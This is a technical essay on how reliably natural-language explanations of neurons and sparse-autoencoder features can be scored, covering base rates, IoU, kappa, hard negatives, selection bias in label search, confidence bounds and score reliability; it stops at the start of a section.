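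Bau and colleagues describe IoU as "comparable across networks", which is fair for any single concept because p and q are then about the same in every network. Scores for different concepts are not comparable in this way, yet the procedure compares them whenever it picks the label with the highest IoU. Suppose a unit is active on 0.5% of all pixels. If 60% of its active pixels are red and red covers 10% of all pixels, the IoU for "red" is 0.029. If 8% of its active pixels show wheels and wheels cover 0.5% of all pixels, the IoU for "wheel" is 0.042, so the procedure labels the unit a wheel detector. There is a reason to penalise "red", since it would predict activity on twenty times as many pixels as the unit covers. But a reader who sees only the label "wheel" would not guess that most of the unit's active pixels are red.

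The ceiling also weakens Freiesleben's objection that even the best example units have an IoU of only about 0.3. If the concept covers 1.5% of pixels, the highest possible IoU is 0.33, and an IoU of 0.30 means that 92% of the active pixels show the concept. If the concept covers 0.5% of pixels, the same IoU means that 46% of the active pixels show it.

Dividing each IoU by its ceiling would not solve the problem. In the earlier pet neuron example, "animal" has an IoU of 0.5, the highest possible for a concept present in all six pictures. After the division, "animal" would score 1, as high as "pet". Reporting p and q next to the IoU is better, because a reader can then use the formula for x to work out both precision and recall.

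### The same label at four base rates

Suppose a language model uses an explanation to sort texts, as in detection scoring, and correctly identifies 90% of the texts that activate the unit and correctly rules out 90% of the texts that don't. In medical and psychological testing, the first figure is called sensitivity, which is the same as recall here, and the second is called specificity.

On a balanced test with 100 texts of each kind, the explanation produces 90 true positives, 10 false negatives, 10 false positives and 90 true negatives. Its precision is 90/100, or 0.90, and its IoU is 90/110, or 0.82.

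But suppose the unit is active on only one text in a thousand, while sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A million ordinary texts then include 1,000 that activate the unit and 999,000 that don't. The explanation fits 900 of the texts that activate the unit and 99,900 of those that don't. Precision is 900/100,800, or about 0.009, so more than 99% of the texts that fit the explanation leave the unit inactive.

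| Unit active on | Accuracy | Precision | IoU | Cohen's kappa | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of texts | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.084 |

Psychologists faced the same problem when screening for rare traits. *Antecedent Probability and the Efficiency of Psychometric Signs, Patterns, or Cutting Scores* (Meehl and Rosen, 1955) discusses a questionnaire meant to find army recruits who would adjust poorly to service. It flagged 55% of the men who adjusted poorly and 19% of those who adjusted well. If 5% of recruits adjust poorly, the questionnaire would flag 275 of the 500 poor adjusters in a group of 10,000, but also 1,805 men who would adjust well. Only 13% of the flagged men would adjust poorly. The questionnaire would classify about 80% of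 all recruits correctly, while passing everyone would classify 95% correctly.

Meehl and Rosen also state that a positive result is more likely right than wrong only if the ratio of people with the condition to people without it is greater than the false-positive rate divided by the sensitivity. For the explanation above, that threshold is 0.1/0.9, or one to nine. A text that fits the explanation is therefore more likely than not to activate the unit only if the unit is active on more than 10% of texts, which would be unusually often for an SAE feature. For a unit active on one text in a thousand, the explanation would need a specificity above 99.9% at the same sensitivity.

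In the extra-labels test of Oikarinen and colleagues, accuracy and AUC fell noticeably for simulated units active on more than 10% of inputs, but the drop shrank towards zero for rarer units. Balanced accuracy also falls less for rarer units. Doubling the positive labels of a perfect explanation adds as many false positives as there are active inputs. If the unit is active on a fraction p of inputs, the false-positive rate becomes p / (1 − p) and balanced accuracy falls by half that amount. The fall is 0.056 if the unit is active on 10% of inputs and 0.0005 if it is active on 0.1%. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5 in both cases.

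The base rate also depends on whether an explanation is scored on single tokens or whole excerpts. If a feature is active on one token in 10,000, independently of the other tokens, it is active somewhere in about 0.6% of 64-token excerpts. An explanation with 90% sensitivity and specificity would have a precision of about 5% on whole excerpts and 0.1% on single tokens.

### How much a perfect score on a small test rules out

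Many real explanations probably have a specificity far above 90%. Few random texts, for example, could be mistaken for a passage about tight ends in American football. But a small test can't distinguish a specificity of 98% from one of 99.99%, and for a rare feature this difference determines whether the label is useful for predicting when the feature is active.

Suppose a label makes no mistake on n randomly chosen inactive texts. With 95% confidence, its false-positive rate r is then at most the value that solves (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05. For a unit that is active on one text in a thousand, and a label that also catches every activating text, this gives the following limits:

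| Inactive texts in the test | Highest plausible false-positive rate | Lowest plausible precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 14% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50% |

The first three rows match published practice. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) used 10 random inactive sentences per feature for detection scoring. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used 20 in a 2024 account of detection and fuzzing, and Paulo and colleagues used 100 for their main comparisons. None of these tests could show that even half of the texts that fit a label would activate a feature this rare. A reader may have good reasons to think the label rarely applies to ordinary text, but those reasons come from knowledge of the language, not from the score.

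EleutherAI describes random counterexamples as "a weak signal for precision" and expects the problem to get worse as SAEs grow and their features become rarer and more specific. The team also had a language model write ten sentences that should activate a feature according to its explanation. For a significant fraction of the explanations, the sentences did not activate the feature. The writing model may have caused some of these failures, but they would also occur if many explanations left out a necessary part of the context.

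### What kappa corrects and what it does not

Cohen's kappa is a standard way to remove the agreement that chance alone would produce. Cohen introduced it in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960) for two people who sort the same cases into categories. If pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it measures the agreement between whether the unit is active and whether the explanation applies. On the balanced test, the unit is active on half the examples and the explanation applies to half, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Observed agreement is 0.9, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.80.

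If the unit is active on one text in a thousand, the explanation applies to 10.08% of texts. By chance, the two would agree that a text is positive in 0.001 × 0.1008 of cases and that it is negative in 0.999 × 0.8992, for a total of 0.8984. The observed agreement of 0.9 is barely higher, so kappa is only 0.016. An explanation that applied to no text would agree with the unit 99.9% of the time and have a kappa of 0.

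Statisticians have long argued about this dependence on the base rate. Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990), in *High Agreement but Low Kappa*, call it a paradox that two raters can agree on most cases and still get a low kappa because nearly all the cases belong to one category. A low kappa is fair for an explanation of a rare unit, since almost all the explanation's predictions of activity are wrong. But kappa is a poor way to rank units of different rarity. Two explanations with 90% sensitivity and specificity separate active from inactive texts equally well, but kappa is 0.59 for a unit active on 10% of texts and 0.016 for one active on 0.1%.

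Kappa also adds little to F1 for rare units. In terms of the four counts, it is

κ = 2(TP × TN − FP × FN) / [(TP + FP)(FP + TN) + (TP + FN)(FN + TN)]

When the true negatives far outnumber everything else, the terms without TN hardly matter, and kappa approaches 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which is F1. In the example with one activating text in a thousand, F1 is 0.018 and kappa is 0.016. Leaving out the easy inactive cases therefore gives F1 most of the benefit of a chance correction. But neither measure can correct for a sample with the wrong mixture of texts. Kappa on the balanced test is 0.80 however rare the unit is in practice.

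### The neuron for the year 2000

An explanation can get a perfect score on such a sample even when half of it is wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" and an explanation that reads "year 2000 and 2001". The paper considers a simulation test with ten excerpts. Five contain the neuron's strongest activations, so they contain "2000" and the explanation correctly predicts activity there. The other five are random excerpts from a large corpus. They probably mention neither year, in which case the explanation correctly predicts no activity.

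The mistake can come to light only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If n% of the corpus does, the probability of this is

1 − (1 − n/100)⁵ ≈ 5n%

If one excerpt in a thousand mentions 2001, the test has a 0.5% chance of including one. It would take about 3,000 random excerpts to raise that chance to 95%. Random excerpts that include "2000" but not "2001" don't help, since the explanation is right about those.

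The test could still catch the mistake, because years often appear together, as in "between 2000 and 2001", and one of the five top excerpts might contain both. Simulation compares predictions token by token, so the false prediction on "2001" would then lower the score. Top-activating excerpts can therefore expose an overly broad label, but only if the things it wrongly includes tend to appear near the real trigger.

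The paper's alternative is to sample from the explanation itself. The team had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and put each one in a sentence. For "2000 and 2001", about half of the sentences would contain "2001", so the explanation would have a precision of about 0.5. The team applied this to 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. Average precision was 0.64, so about a third of the sentences that fit an explanation didn't activate its neuron. Some of the mistakes resembled the invented one. The neuron explained as "years, specifically four-digit years" activated on 1959 in a sentence about Castro but not on 2003 in another sentence. The neuron explained as "days of the week" activated on Wednesday in a sentence about a music class but not on Thursday in one about grocery shopping.

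Sampling from the explanation also changes the base rates, because it gives common and rare examples of a concept similar weight. If the explanation covers "2000" and "2001" but the neuron activates only on "2000", a test with equal numbers of each will find that 50% of the examples activate it. If "2000" were ten times as common as "2001" in real text, the figure there would be about 91%. The 91% is a better guide to how well the label will predict activations on ordinary text, but the test with equal numbers is more informative about whether the neuron represents both years.

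### Hard negatives

A less artificial way to find these mistakes is to search real text for hard negatives, which are inputs that resemble the ones that activate a unit but leave it inactive. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", which somebody might label as just the word "stop". Suppose one text in 500 contains "stop" in some other context. Twenty random inactive texts would include at least one of these only 4% of the time, so the label would usually get a perfect score. If all twenty contained "stop" in other contexts, the label would be wrong about every one, and its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

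Published labels go wrong in a similar way. *SAEExplainer* describes a feature that responds to the programming language Dart but whose existing label was about web development instructions. Texts written to fit the label did not activate the feature. Random texts would seldom reveal this error, because few are about web development, but a JavaScript tutorial would be a good hard negative.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, select hard negatives by looking for inactive sentences that are similar to the feature's activating ones, so that an explanation has to state what separates the two groups. They report that these sentences falsify explanations more effectively and expose biases in existing interpretability methods, which tend to produce explanations that are too broad and don't account for features that respond to several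 things. They also write explanations in a structured format with separate components and refine them over several rounds with a tree-based procedure. Both changes improved the quality of the explanations. With several components, an explanation can describe a feature's different triggers separately instead of using one vague phrase for all of them.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes a similar search. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that learns features from two sets of activations at once, here from a language model before and after chat training. The procedure joins all of a feature's activating examples into one string and uses a small language model to turn the string into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then embeds each stretch of text where the feature is inactive and selects those with the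 most similar embeddings. The paper calls telling activating examples from these similar texts "a strictly harder task" than telling them from random ones. Scores from the two tests are therefore not comparable, and a detection score of 0.75 against similar texts could reflect a better explanation than 0.85 against random ones.

A text can be a near miss without being similar in meaning. For the "stop" feature, the most revealing counterexamples share a word with the activating texts and may have nothing else in common with them. EleutherAI also tried using texts that activate a different feature with a similar decoder direction. But a text may activate both features, in which case it isn't a counterexample, and the team said its method didn't fully account for this.

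A language model can also write the counterexamples. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* for features that seemed to track reasoning. They also inserted a few tokens associated with a feature into text without reasoning, which activated 45% to 90% of the candidate features, depending on the set-up. A comparison with random text would not have shown that a few words were enough to activate these features.

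Hard negatives show that a label is too broad, but they don't show how often this matters. Suppose "stop" follows "don't" or "won't" in one text in 5,000 and appears in other contexts in one text in 500. The label "stop" then has a precision of about 9%. If both kinds of text were equally common, its precision would be 50%. The test with twenty hard negatives gives the same result in both cases.

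To estimate precision, a researcher has to put the real frequencies back in. If a share s of the inactive texts are near misses, the overall false-positive rate is

s × (error rate on near misses) + (1 − s) × (error rate on the rest)

The weighting that made oversampling harmless in the study of human ratings follows the same principle. Suppose a unit is active on 0.1% of texts and its label covers all of them. The label also wrongly covers all near misses, which make up 0.2% of texts, and 0.01% of the remaining texts. Precision is then about 0.32. A test with only random negatives would probably have given a precision close to 1, and one with only hard negatives would have given 0.5 if it used equal numbers of active and inactive texts.

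### When a balanced sample is good enough

Researchers who use balanced samples know that most text does not activate a given feature, but they choose the method mainly for practical reasons. If a feature is active on one text in a thousand, a uniform sample would need about 100,000 texts to include 100 activating ones, while a balanced sample would need 200. The uniform test would therefore cost about 500 times as much, whatever the model's price per text. At the prices in EleutherAI's 2024 account, judging five texts for each of a million features cost about $125 with GPT-4o mini. At that rate, testing a million features would cost about $5,000 with balanced samples and $2.5 million with uniform ones.

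They can add that people often need only a ranking, for instance to choose between two labels for a feature. A balanced sample is enough for this if one label has both higher sensitivity and higher specificity than the other. IoU can be written as

IoU = p × sensitivity / [p + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

This rises with both sensitivity and specificity, whatever p is. So the label that does better on the balanced test also does better on ordinary text, provided that the test's inactive texts are a fair sample of all inactive texts and numerous enough to reveal the difference.

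The ranking can reverse when one label covers more of the activity and the other makes fewer false predictions. Suppose the unit is again active on one text in a thousand:

| | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy | Precision on ordinary text | IoU on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad label | 0.95 | 2% | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Narrow label | 0.70 | 0.05% | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

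The broad label scores clearly higher on the balanced test, although its IoU on ordinary text is only about a tenth of the other label's. A larger balanced test would only measure the same misleading difference more precisely.

This also affects comparisons between methods. EleutherAI found that explanations based only on the strongest activations were narrow and scored worse than explanations based on the whole range. Part of that difference is surely real, since the narrow explanations missed the weaker activations. But random negatives hardly penalise a label for being too broad, so the test may also have exaggerated the broader explanations' advantage. If two explainers make about the same proportions of broad and narrow mistakes, this bias largely cancels, and a balanced score is a reasonable way to compare them.

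When two features in a ranking have equal balanced scores, their labels separate the sampled texts equally well, but a reader can't necessarily rely on both labels equally in practice, for example in an alarm for harmful requests. When a label with 90% sensitivity and specificity predicts that a feature is active, the prediction is correct half the time if the feature is active on 10% of texts, but less than 1% of the time if it is active on 0.1%.

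## Does choosing the best-scoring label inflate its score?

Many labelling methods choose a label by its score. Network Dissection, for example, keeps the concept with the highest IoU. The winning score tends to be too high, an effect statisticians call selection bias. Each measured score is the label's true score (the one it would get on unlimited inputs of the same kind) plus an error that depends on which inputs are in the probing set, and a label is more likely to win if its error is positive.

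### The best of many noisy scores

*Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in AI-assisted science, gives a formula for the extreme case in which there is nothing to find. Suppose a researcher runs m independent analyses of noise, and each result follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a single result is at or below t with probability Φ(t), then the best of the m results is at or below t with probability Φ(t)^m, because all m must be. A single result exceeds 1.64 5% of the time, while the best of 1,000 almost always does and has a median of about 3.2.

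The same happens with labels. Suppose 1,000 candidate labels for a unit all have a true IoU of 0.10, and the errors in their measured IoUs are independent. If each IoU is measured on 100 cases where the unit or the concept is present, the highest will typically be about 0.21. With 1,000 such cases it will be about 0.13, and with 10,000 about 0.11.

Real candidates are less alike than this. If one label is far better than the rest, it wins regardless of the errors, and the inflation nearly vanishes. Related labels such as "river" and "water" also have related errors, so the effective number of candidates is smaller than the number listed. The inflation is probably worst for units that no label fits well, because many mediocre candidates then have a similar chance of scoring highest.

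A significance test has to allow for the number of candidates too. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), a study of neurons in models for tabular data, calculates how surprising each concept's association with a neuron is, and defines a concept's selectivity as its share of the neuron's total surprise over all C concepts. If neurons and concepts are unrelated, a concept chosen in advance reaches a selectivity of s or more with probability (1 − s)^(C−1). With 1,000 concepts and a selectivity of 0.01, this is about 0.004%. The probability that the best of the 1,000 concepts reaches the same selectivity can be up to 1,000 times as large, or about 4%.

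The Bonferroni correction accounts for this selection by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on the statistics of causal claims about network components, recommends reporting the plain estimate next to the corrected interval so readers can see how much the selection matters.

### From single words to formulas

Single concepts describe many units badly, so Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, joined concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They labeled one unit "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

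This enlarges the search enormously. With Broden's 1,198 concepts, three connectives (AND, OR, AND NOT) and at most three concepts per formula, the count that La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, use gives

1,198 + 3 × 1,198 × 1,197 + 9 × 1,198 × 1,197 × 1,196 ≈ 15 billion formulas

Mu and Andreas used beam search, which examines only a small part of such a space. It first scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten with the highest IoU. It then joins each of those ten to every other concept in each of the three ways, which gives about 33,000 new formulas for the 1,105 concepts in their study. It scores these, keeps the best ten, and extends them in the same way until the formulas reach the maximum length.

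With invented counts, the search might go like this for a unit that is active on 100 pixels:

| Formula | Pixels covered | Covered pixels on which the unit is active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 120 | 50 | 50/170 = 0.29 |
| water OR river | 160 | 75 | 75/185 = 0.41 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 100 | 70 | 70/130 = 0.54 |

Allowing longer formulas cannot lower the best IoU on the searched images, because the search still considers the shorter ones. This also holds for beam search in the version that Makinwa and colleagues describe, which keeps the best-scoring formulas from the old and new ones combined. Mu and Andreas report that mean IoU for the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a network that classifies places rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with up to ten. The mean could not have fallen, so only the size of the increase is informative.

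An extra OR can easily raise the score. Suppose the added concept covers pixels that the old label missed, of which a are active and b are inactive. The active pixels were already part of the union, so the IoU changes from TP/U to (TP + a)/(U + b), where U is the size of the old union. The score rises whenever a/b is greater than the old IoU. At an IoU of 0.05, adding a concept raises the score even if the unit is inactive on 95% of the newly covered pixels.

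The unit is active on only 0.5% of all pixels, so being active on 5% of the added pixels is ten times the chance rate. If that held over many images, it would be a real association. But Makinwa and colleagues kept every concept that appeared in at least five of their 22,210 images, and some concepts that rare will reach 5% by luck.

### A better fit or a truer description

A longer formula can describe a unit more accurately. Network Dissection labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A three-concept formula raised the IoU to 0.12 and a ten-concept formula raised it to 0.17, and these longer formulas list pitches, courts and stadiums. Mu and Andreas conclude that the unit detects sports fields in general, and "bullring" would have misled anyone who relied on it. The ten-concept formula ends by excluding railings, but it is less clear that the unit does the same.

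Some of the added clauses correctly predicted how networks would respond to edited images. A unit labelled as detecting water that is not blue contributes strongly to the prediction "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas turned the water in one picture blue, several networks changed their prediction to "grotto". A clause that only fitted noise would be unlikely to predict this change, although the published examples are a selection of cases that worked.

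Unique labels are weaker evidence that units are specialised than they seem. With single concepts, only 42% of the labels that Mu and Andreas found belonged to one unit alone, compared with 97% for formulas of up to three concepts. They take this increase as evidence of specialisation, but with billions of formulas available, small chance differences would be enough to give two nearly identical units different labels.

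An uninformative formula can also have a high IoU. La Rosa and colleagues divided each unit's activations into five ranges and searched for a formula for each range. The lowest range had the highest average IoU, 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the highest range. Most labels for the lowest range were of the type "Black OR Blue OR Grey", which the search also returns for untrained networks. Low activations and common colours both cover many pixels, so they overlap a good deal anyway.

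Until recently nobody knew how far beam search fell short of the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin's algorithm finds the best formula of up to three concepts, so the two can now be compared. For each unfinished formula, it calculates upper and lower limits on the IoU that any extension could reach, and it discards a formula once its upper limit falls below the best lower limit found so far. On Broden, the algorithm took about as long per unit as ordinary beam search. Beam search returned a different formula from the best one for 9% of units in a ResNet, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet.

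Where beam search and the optimal algorithm differed, beam search's average IoU was only 0.002 to 0.004 lower. Missing the optimum therefore reduces fit very little, but it can change the label. In roughly three quarters or more of these cases, the optimal formula contained different concepts. In others, the two formulas had the same IoU. For example, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room" for one unit, and the optimal algorithm returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". These formulas differ only on ball pits in dining rooms, and the dataset has none. La Rosa and Gilpin prefer the second because it involves no untested claim about ball pits.

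"Optimal" here means optimal on the probing set. A more thorough search removes the errors of beam search but not selection bias, which it may slightly increase. La Rosa and Gilpin also note that the highest attainable IoU would approach 1 if formulas could be any length. Such a formula would describe the annotated images in great detail but might predict little about new ones.

Grading with a different score from the one used in the search helps only if the search does not use the second score. Makinwa and colleagues measured the correlation between each unit's detection accuracy and how often the network correctly classified the relevant images. The correlation was 0.33 for formulas chosen by IoU. It fell to 0.22 when they also used detection accuracy to choose the formulas, and was 0.34 when they used detection accuracy only to decide when to stop adding concepts.

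### A limit on the error

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how far the best label's score can be from its true value. They treat labelling as machine learning in reverse, because it searches for a concept that matches a given unit, while training searches for a network that matches given human labels. The theory of overfitting, which puts a bound on how much better a network can perform on its training data than on new data, then applies to labels too.

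Start with one label, fixed in advance. Let n be the number of independent cases in which the unit is active or the concept is present. IoU is the share of these cases in which both are true. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the measured share differs from the true one by more than r with probability at most δ, if

r = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

For a list of |C| candidates, each label gets an error allowance of δ/|C| in place of δ. The chance that any label at all exceeds its margin is then at most δ, and the margin becomes

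r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

Because this covers every label on the list at once, it also covers the winner. With 1,000 candidates, 95% confidence and 1,000 cases, r is √(ln(40,000)/2,000), or about 0.07. Other list lengths give these figures:

| Candidate labels | Margin with 1,000 cases | Cases needed for a margin of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.043 | 18,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.073 | 53,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.082 | 68,000 |
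| 15 billion | 0.12 | 136,000 |

(The paper's main table defines the quantities under the root as frequencies, which add up to at most 1. Read literally, it would give a margin above 2 for a score that cannot exceed 1. The derivation in the appendix shows that Yan and colleagues mean counts.)

The number of candidate labels matters less than the amount of data, because it enters only through a logarithm. If a unit is active on 0.5% of inputs and the concept occurs only when the unit is active, collecting 53,000 cases takes more than ten million inputs.

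The winning label's true score is also at most 2r below the highest true score on the list. A researcher would need about 3.4 million independent cases to guarantee that the winner among 15 billion formulas has a true score within 0.004 of the best. The differences between beam search and the optimal algorithm are therefore too small for this bound to certify on most datasets.

Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because its bound must hold even for the noisiest possible score. Measured IoU varies much less from sample to sample when the true value is 0.04 than when it is 0.5. With the same 1,000 candidates and 1,000 cases, a normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.025 for a true IoU of 0.04, compared with 0.07 from Hoeffding's inequality.

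But the formula gives a margin that is far too small if n counts pixels. The pixels of one image are not independent, because if one pixel shows water, its neighbours probably do too. Suppose 53 images contribute 1,000 pixels each, and pixels of the same image have a correlation of 0.5. The usual formula for clustered samples then gives an effective sample size of 53,000/(1 + 999 × 0.5), or about 106 independent cases. This makes the margin for 1,000 candidates 0.22 instead of 0.01.

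Yan and colleagues also simulated how quickly different scores stabilize as the dataset grows. Accuracy stabilized fastest, and AUC was slow for a concept present in one input in a thousand. This is no reason to prefer accuracy, because a score with a small sampling error can still measure the wrong thing, and accuracy failed both of the tests with damaged labels.

### Returning several labels

Reporting only the best-scoring label hides near-ties. Yan and colleagues propose a method called Bootstrap Explanation, which returns a set of plausible labels. It draws, say, 100 new datasets from the probing set, each as large as the original, with replacement, so some images appear several times in a dataset and others not at all. It then runs the labelling method on each dataset, counts how often each label scores best, and collects the most frequent winners until they account for a chosen number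 of runs, such as 95 of the 100. In one test, 100 runs added only about 30% to the computing time, because the network had to process each image only once.

For Network Dissection on a ResNet-50 image classifier, the most frequent label scored highest in 79% of the runs on average, and covering 90% of the runs took 2.1 labels. For CLIP-Dissect, which assesses concepts using a model trained on images and text, the figures were 67% and 3.1. Results varied a lot between networks. On a ConvNeXt-Base, Network Dissection's most frequent label scored highest in only 28% of the runs, so reporting a single label for each unit would hide a great deal of uncertainty.

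The paper adds a guarantee that the set contains the right label. It assumes that this label is on the candidate list and that its true score is higher than every other candidate's by at least some gap Δ. Let p be the highest probability, given Δ and the amount of data, that a single run picks a wrong label. The main text and the appendix then give different sums for the guarantee, and neither is what the argument supports. If a set that accounts for at least 95 of 100 runs lacks the right label, at least 95 runs must have picked a wrong one. So the probability that the set contains the right label is at least the probability that no more than 94 runs go wrong:

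P(right label in the set) ≥ Σ C(100, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to 94

where C(100, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of 100. For p = 0.1 this is practically 1. The sum in the main text gives 0.02, which is true but useless, and the one in the appendix gives practically 0.

Even the corrected sum holds only if the runs err independently, and they don't, because they all resample the same probing set. If the original images favour a wrong label, most runs will choose it too. In the extreme case all runs agree, and the guarantee shrinks to that of a single run, 1 − p. A small p also requires a lot of data. With 1,000 candidates and IoU as the score, a p of 0.05 requires about 2,100 independent cases if Δ is 0.1, and about 212,000 if Δ is 0.01. The label set still measures how easily the winner changes, but its 95% is not the probability that it contains the correct label.

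### Scoring on fresh data

A simpler remedy is to choose the label on one part of the data and score it on another. Because the label is fixed before scoring starts, the margin has to cover only that label instead of the whole list. With 1,000 cases, the margin falls to 0.043, and the score is no longer too high on average. For image data, all pixels of an image have to be in the same part.

Simulation scoring already works this way. But fresh data no longer prevents inflation once somebody uses it to choose again. If an explainer rewrites a label until its held-out score is high, the held-out texts have become part of the search. The same happens when a researcher ranks many units by score and presents the best. Some of the few neurons that reached 0.8 in OpenAI's study probably did so by luck, so the group's average would be somewhat lower on another sample of texts.

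*Certified Interventional Fidelity* recommends comparing two finished labels by scoring both on the same inputs and analysing the differences. Much of the noise is common to both scores and cancels out, so this often takes far fewer inputs than estimating each score separately.

Fresh data can also come from a generator. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) has a text-to-image model produce pictures for every candidate label and measures the neuron's average activation on each set. The score is

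(average for the chosen label − lowest average) / (highest average − lowest average)

This avoids reusing the images used in the search. But a score of 1 only means that no other candidate's pictures activated the neuron more strongly, so the best label on a poor list would also get 1.

Held-out scoring cannot reveal that the right concept is missing from the list. Mu and Andreas describe a unit labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which seems to detect vertical rails. Broden has no annotation for vertical rails, so the search combined objects that have them. The label should score about as well on new images from the same collection, because cradles there still have rails, but it would fail on a picture of a prison cell. Splitting the dataset also would not settle the dispute about ball pits in dining rooms, since neither half contains any.

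La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, address the missing concepts by replacing the human annotations with a segmentation model that marks any concept a user names. A user who suspects vertical rails can add them to the list and search again. The marks are only as good as the segmentation model, and the user still has to think of the concept. The longer list widens the margin only slightly, and scoring the chosen label on fresh images removes that increase.

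## Would the same feature get the same score again?

Scoring a finished label on fresh texts keeps selection from inflating the score, but a different set of fresh texts would give a somewhat different score. Using another explainer or rewording the label might also change the score. The feature is the same in every case, so if the score varies a lot, it is too unreliable for deciding which features have good explanations.

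### A ratio of two variances

Researchers often measure reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC). Suppose somebody scores many features several times and changes only one thing between runs, such as the texts. The scores vary partly because some features do better than others every time, and partly because each feature's own score moves from run to run. The ICC is the share of the total variance that comes from the lasting differences:

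ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

It is 1 if every feature gets the same score in every run, and 0 if a feature's score in one run doesn't help predict its score in the next. By a common convention, values below 0.5 are poor, values from 0.5 to 0.75 are moderate, and values above 0.75 are good.

An ICC can be low because the scores are noisy or because the features hardly differ. Three invented cases, with standard deviations in the first two columns, show how:

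| Lasting differences between features | Changes between runs | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 0.017 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

A single score is nearly meaningless if it changes by 0.45 between runs. If it changes by only 0.05, it shows fairly well where a feature falls on the scale, and the ICC is low only because all the features have almost the same score. Such scores still can't rank the features, but this kind of unreliability is much less worrying.

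### Changing the texts, the explainer or the wording

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (ETH Zürich, ICML 2026) measured ICCs for SAE features in two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with a target of about 250 active features per experiment. Gemini Flash wrote most of the explanations and did all the scoring.

The team computed simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores. For purity, a language model rates how clearly each text expresses the concept, and the score is high if the feature activates most strongly on texts that express it clearly.

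Each experiment changed one thing. For the corpus, the team compared the Pile (the mixed collection on which the SAEs were trained), C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia and GitHub code. For the draw, it picked ten texts at random from each feature's 100 most strongly activating ones, five times over, and wrote and scored a new explanation each time. It also replaced Gemini Flash with GPT-4o mini as the explainer, and it reworded each explanation three times. These are the ICCs, with Pythia first and Apertus second:

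| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording an explanation makes little difference to its simulation and detection scores. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, so it might have treated its own rewordings as equivalent too readily. But when GPT-4o mini wrote them, the ICC stayed above 0.8 for simulation and detection, though it fell to 0.46 for purity.

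An ICC only measures how stable scores are under the kind of change the experiment made. The wording experiment used the same texts throughout, so a feature that happened to get easy texts kept that advantage in every version. This luck raised the ICC as if it were a lasting difference between features.

The low reliability across corpora is hard to interpret, as the team points out, because a feature that responds to programming syntax may deserve a different score on GitHub code than on Wikipedia. The team still thinks noise plays a part, because reliability was poor even between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. The corpus also affects which features can be scored. Of 258 Pythia features that were active somewhere in the Pile sample, only 215 were active in the Wikipedia sample.

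Fuzzing scores were unstable throughout, even when only the wording changed. The team concludes that fuzzing responds to surface wording and should not be used alone. But the scoring model may have been mostly guessing, which could make the scores unstable without any change in wording. The average fuzzing score was between 0.51 and 0.57 in every condition, where guessing gives 0.5, while Paulo and colleagues had found a median of about 0.75. The team's conclusion may therefore apply more to this implementation than to fuzzing in general.

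### Noisy scores and features that hardly differ

Both simulation and detection have low ICCs across draws, but for different reasons.

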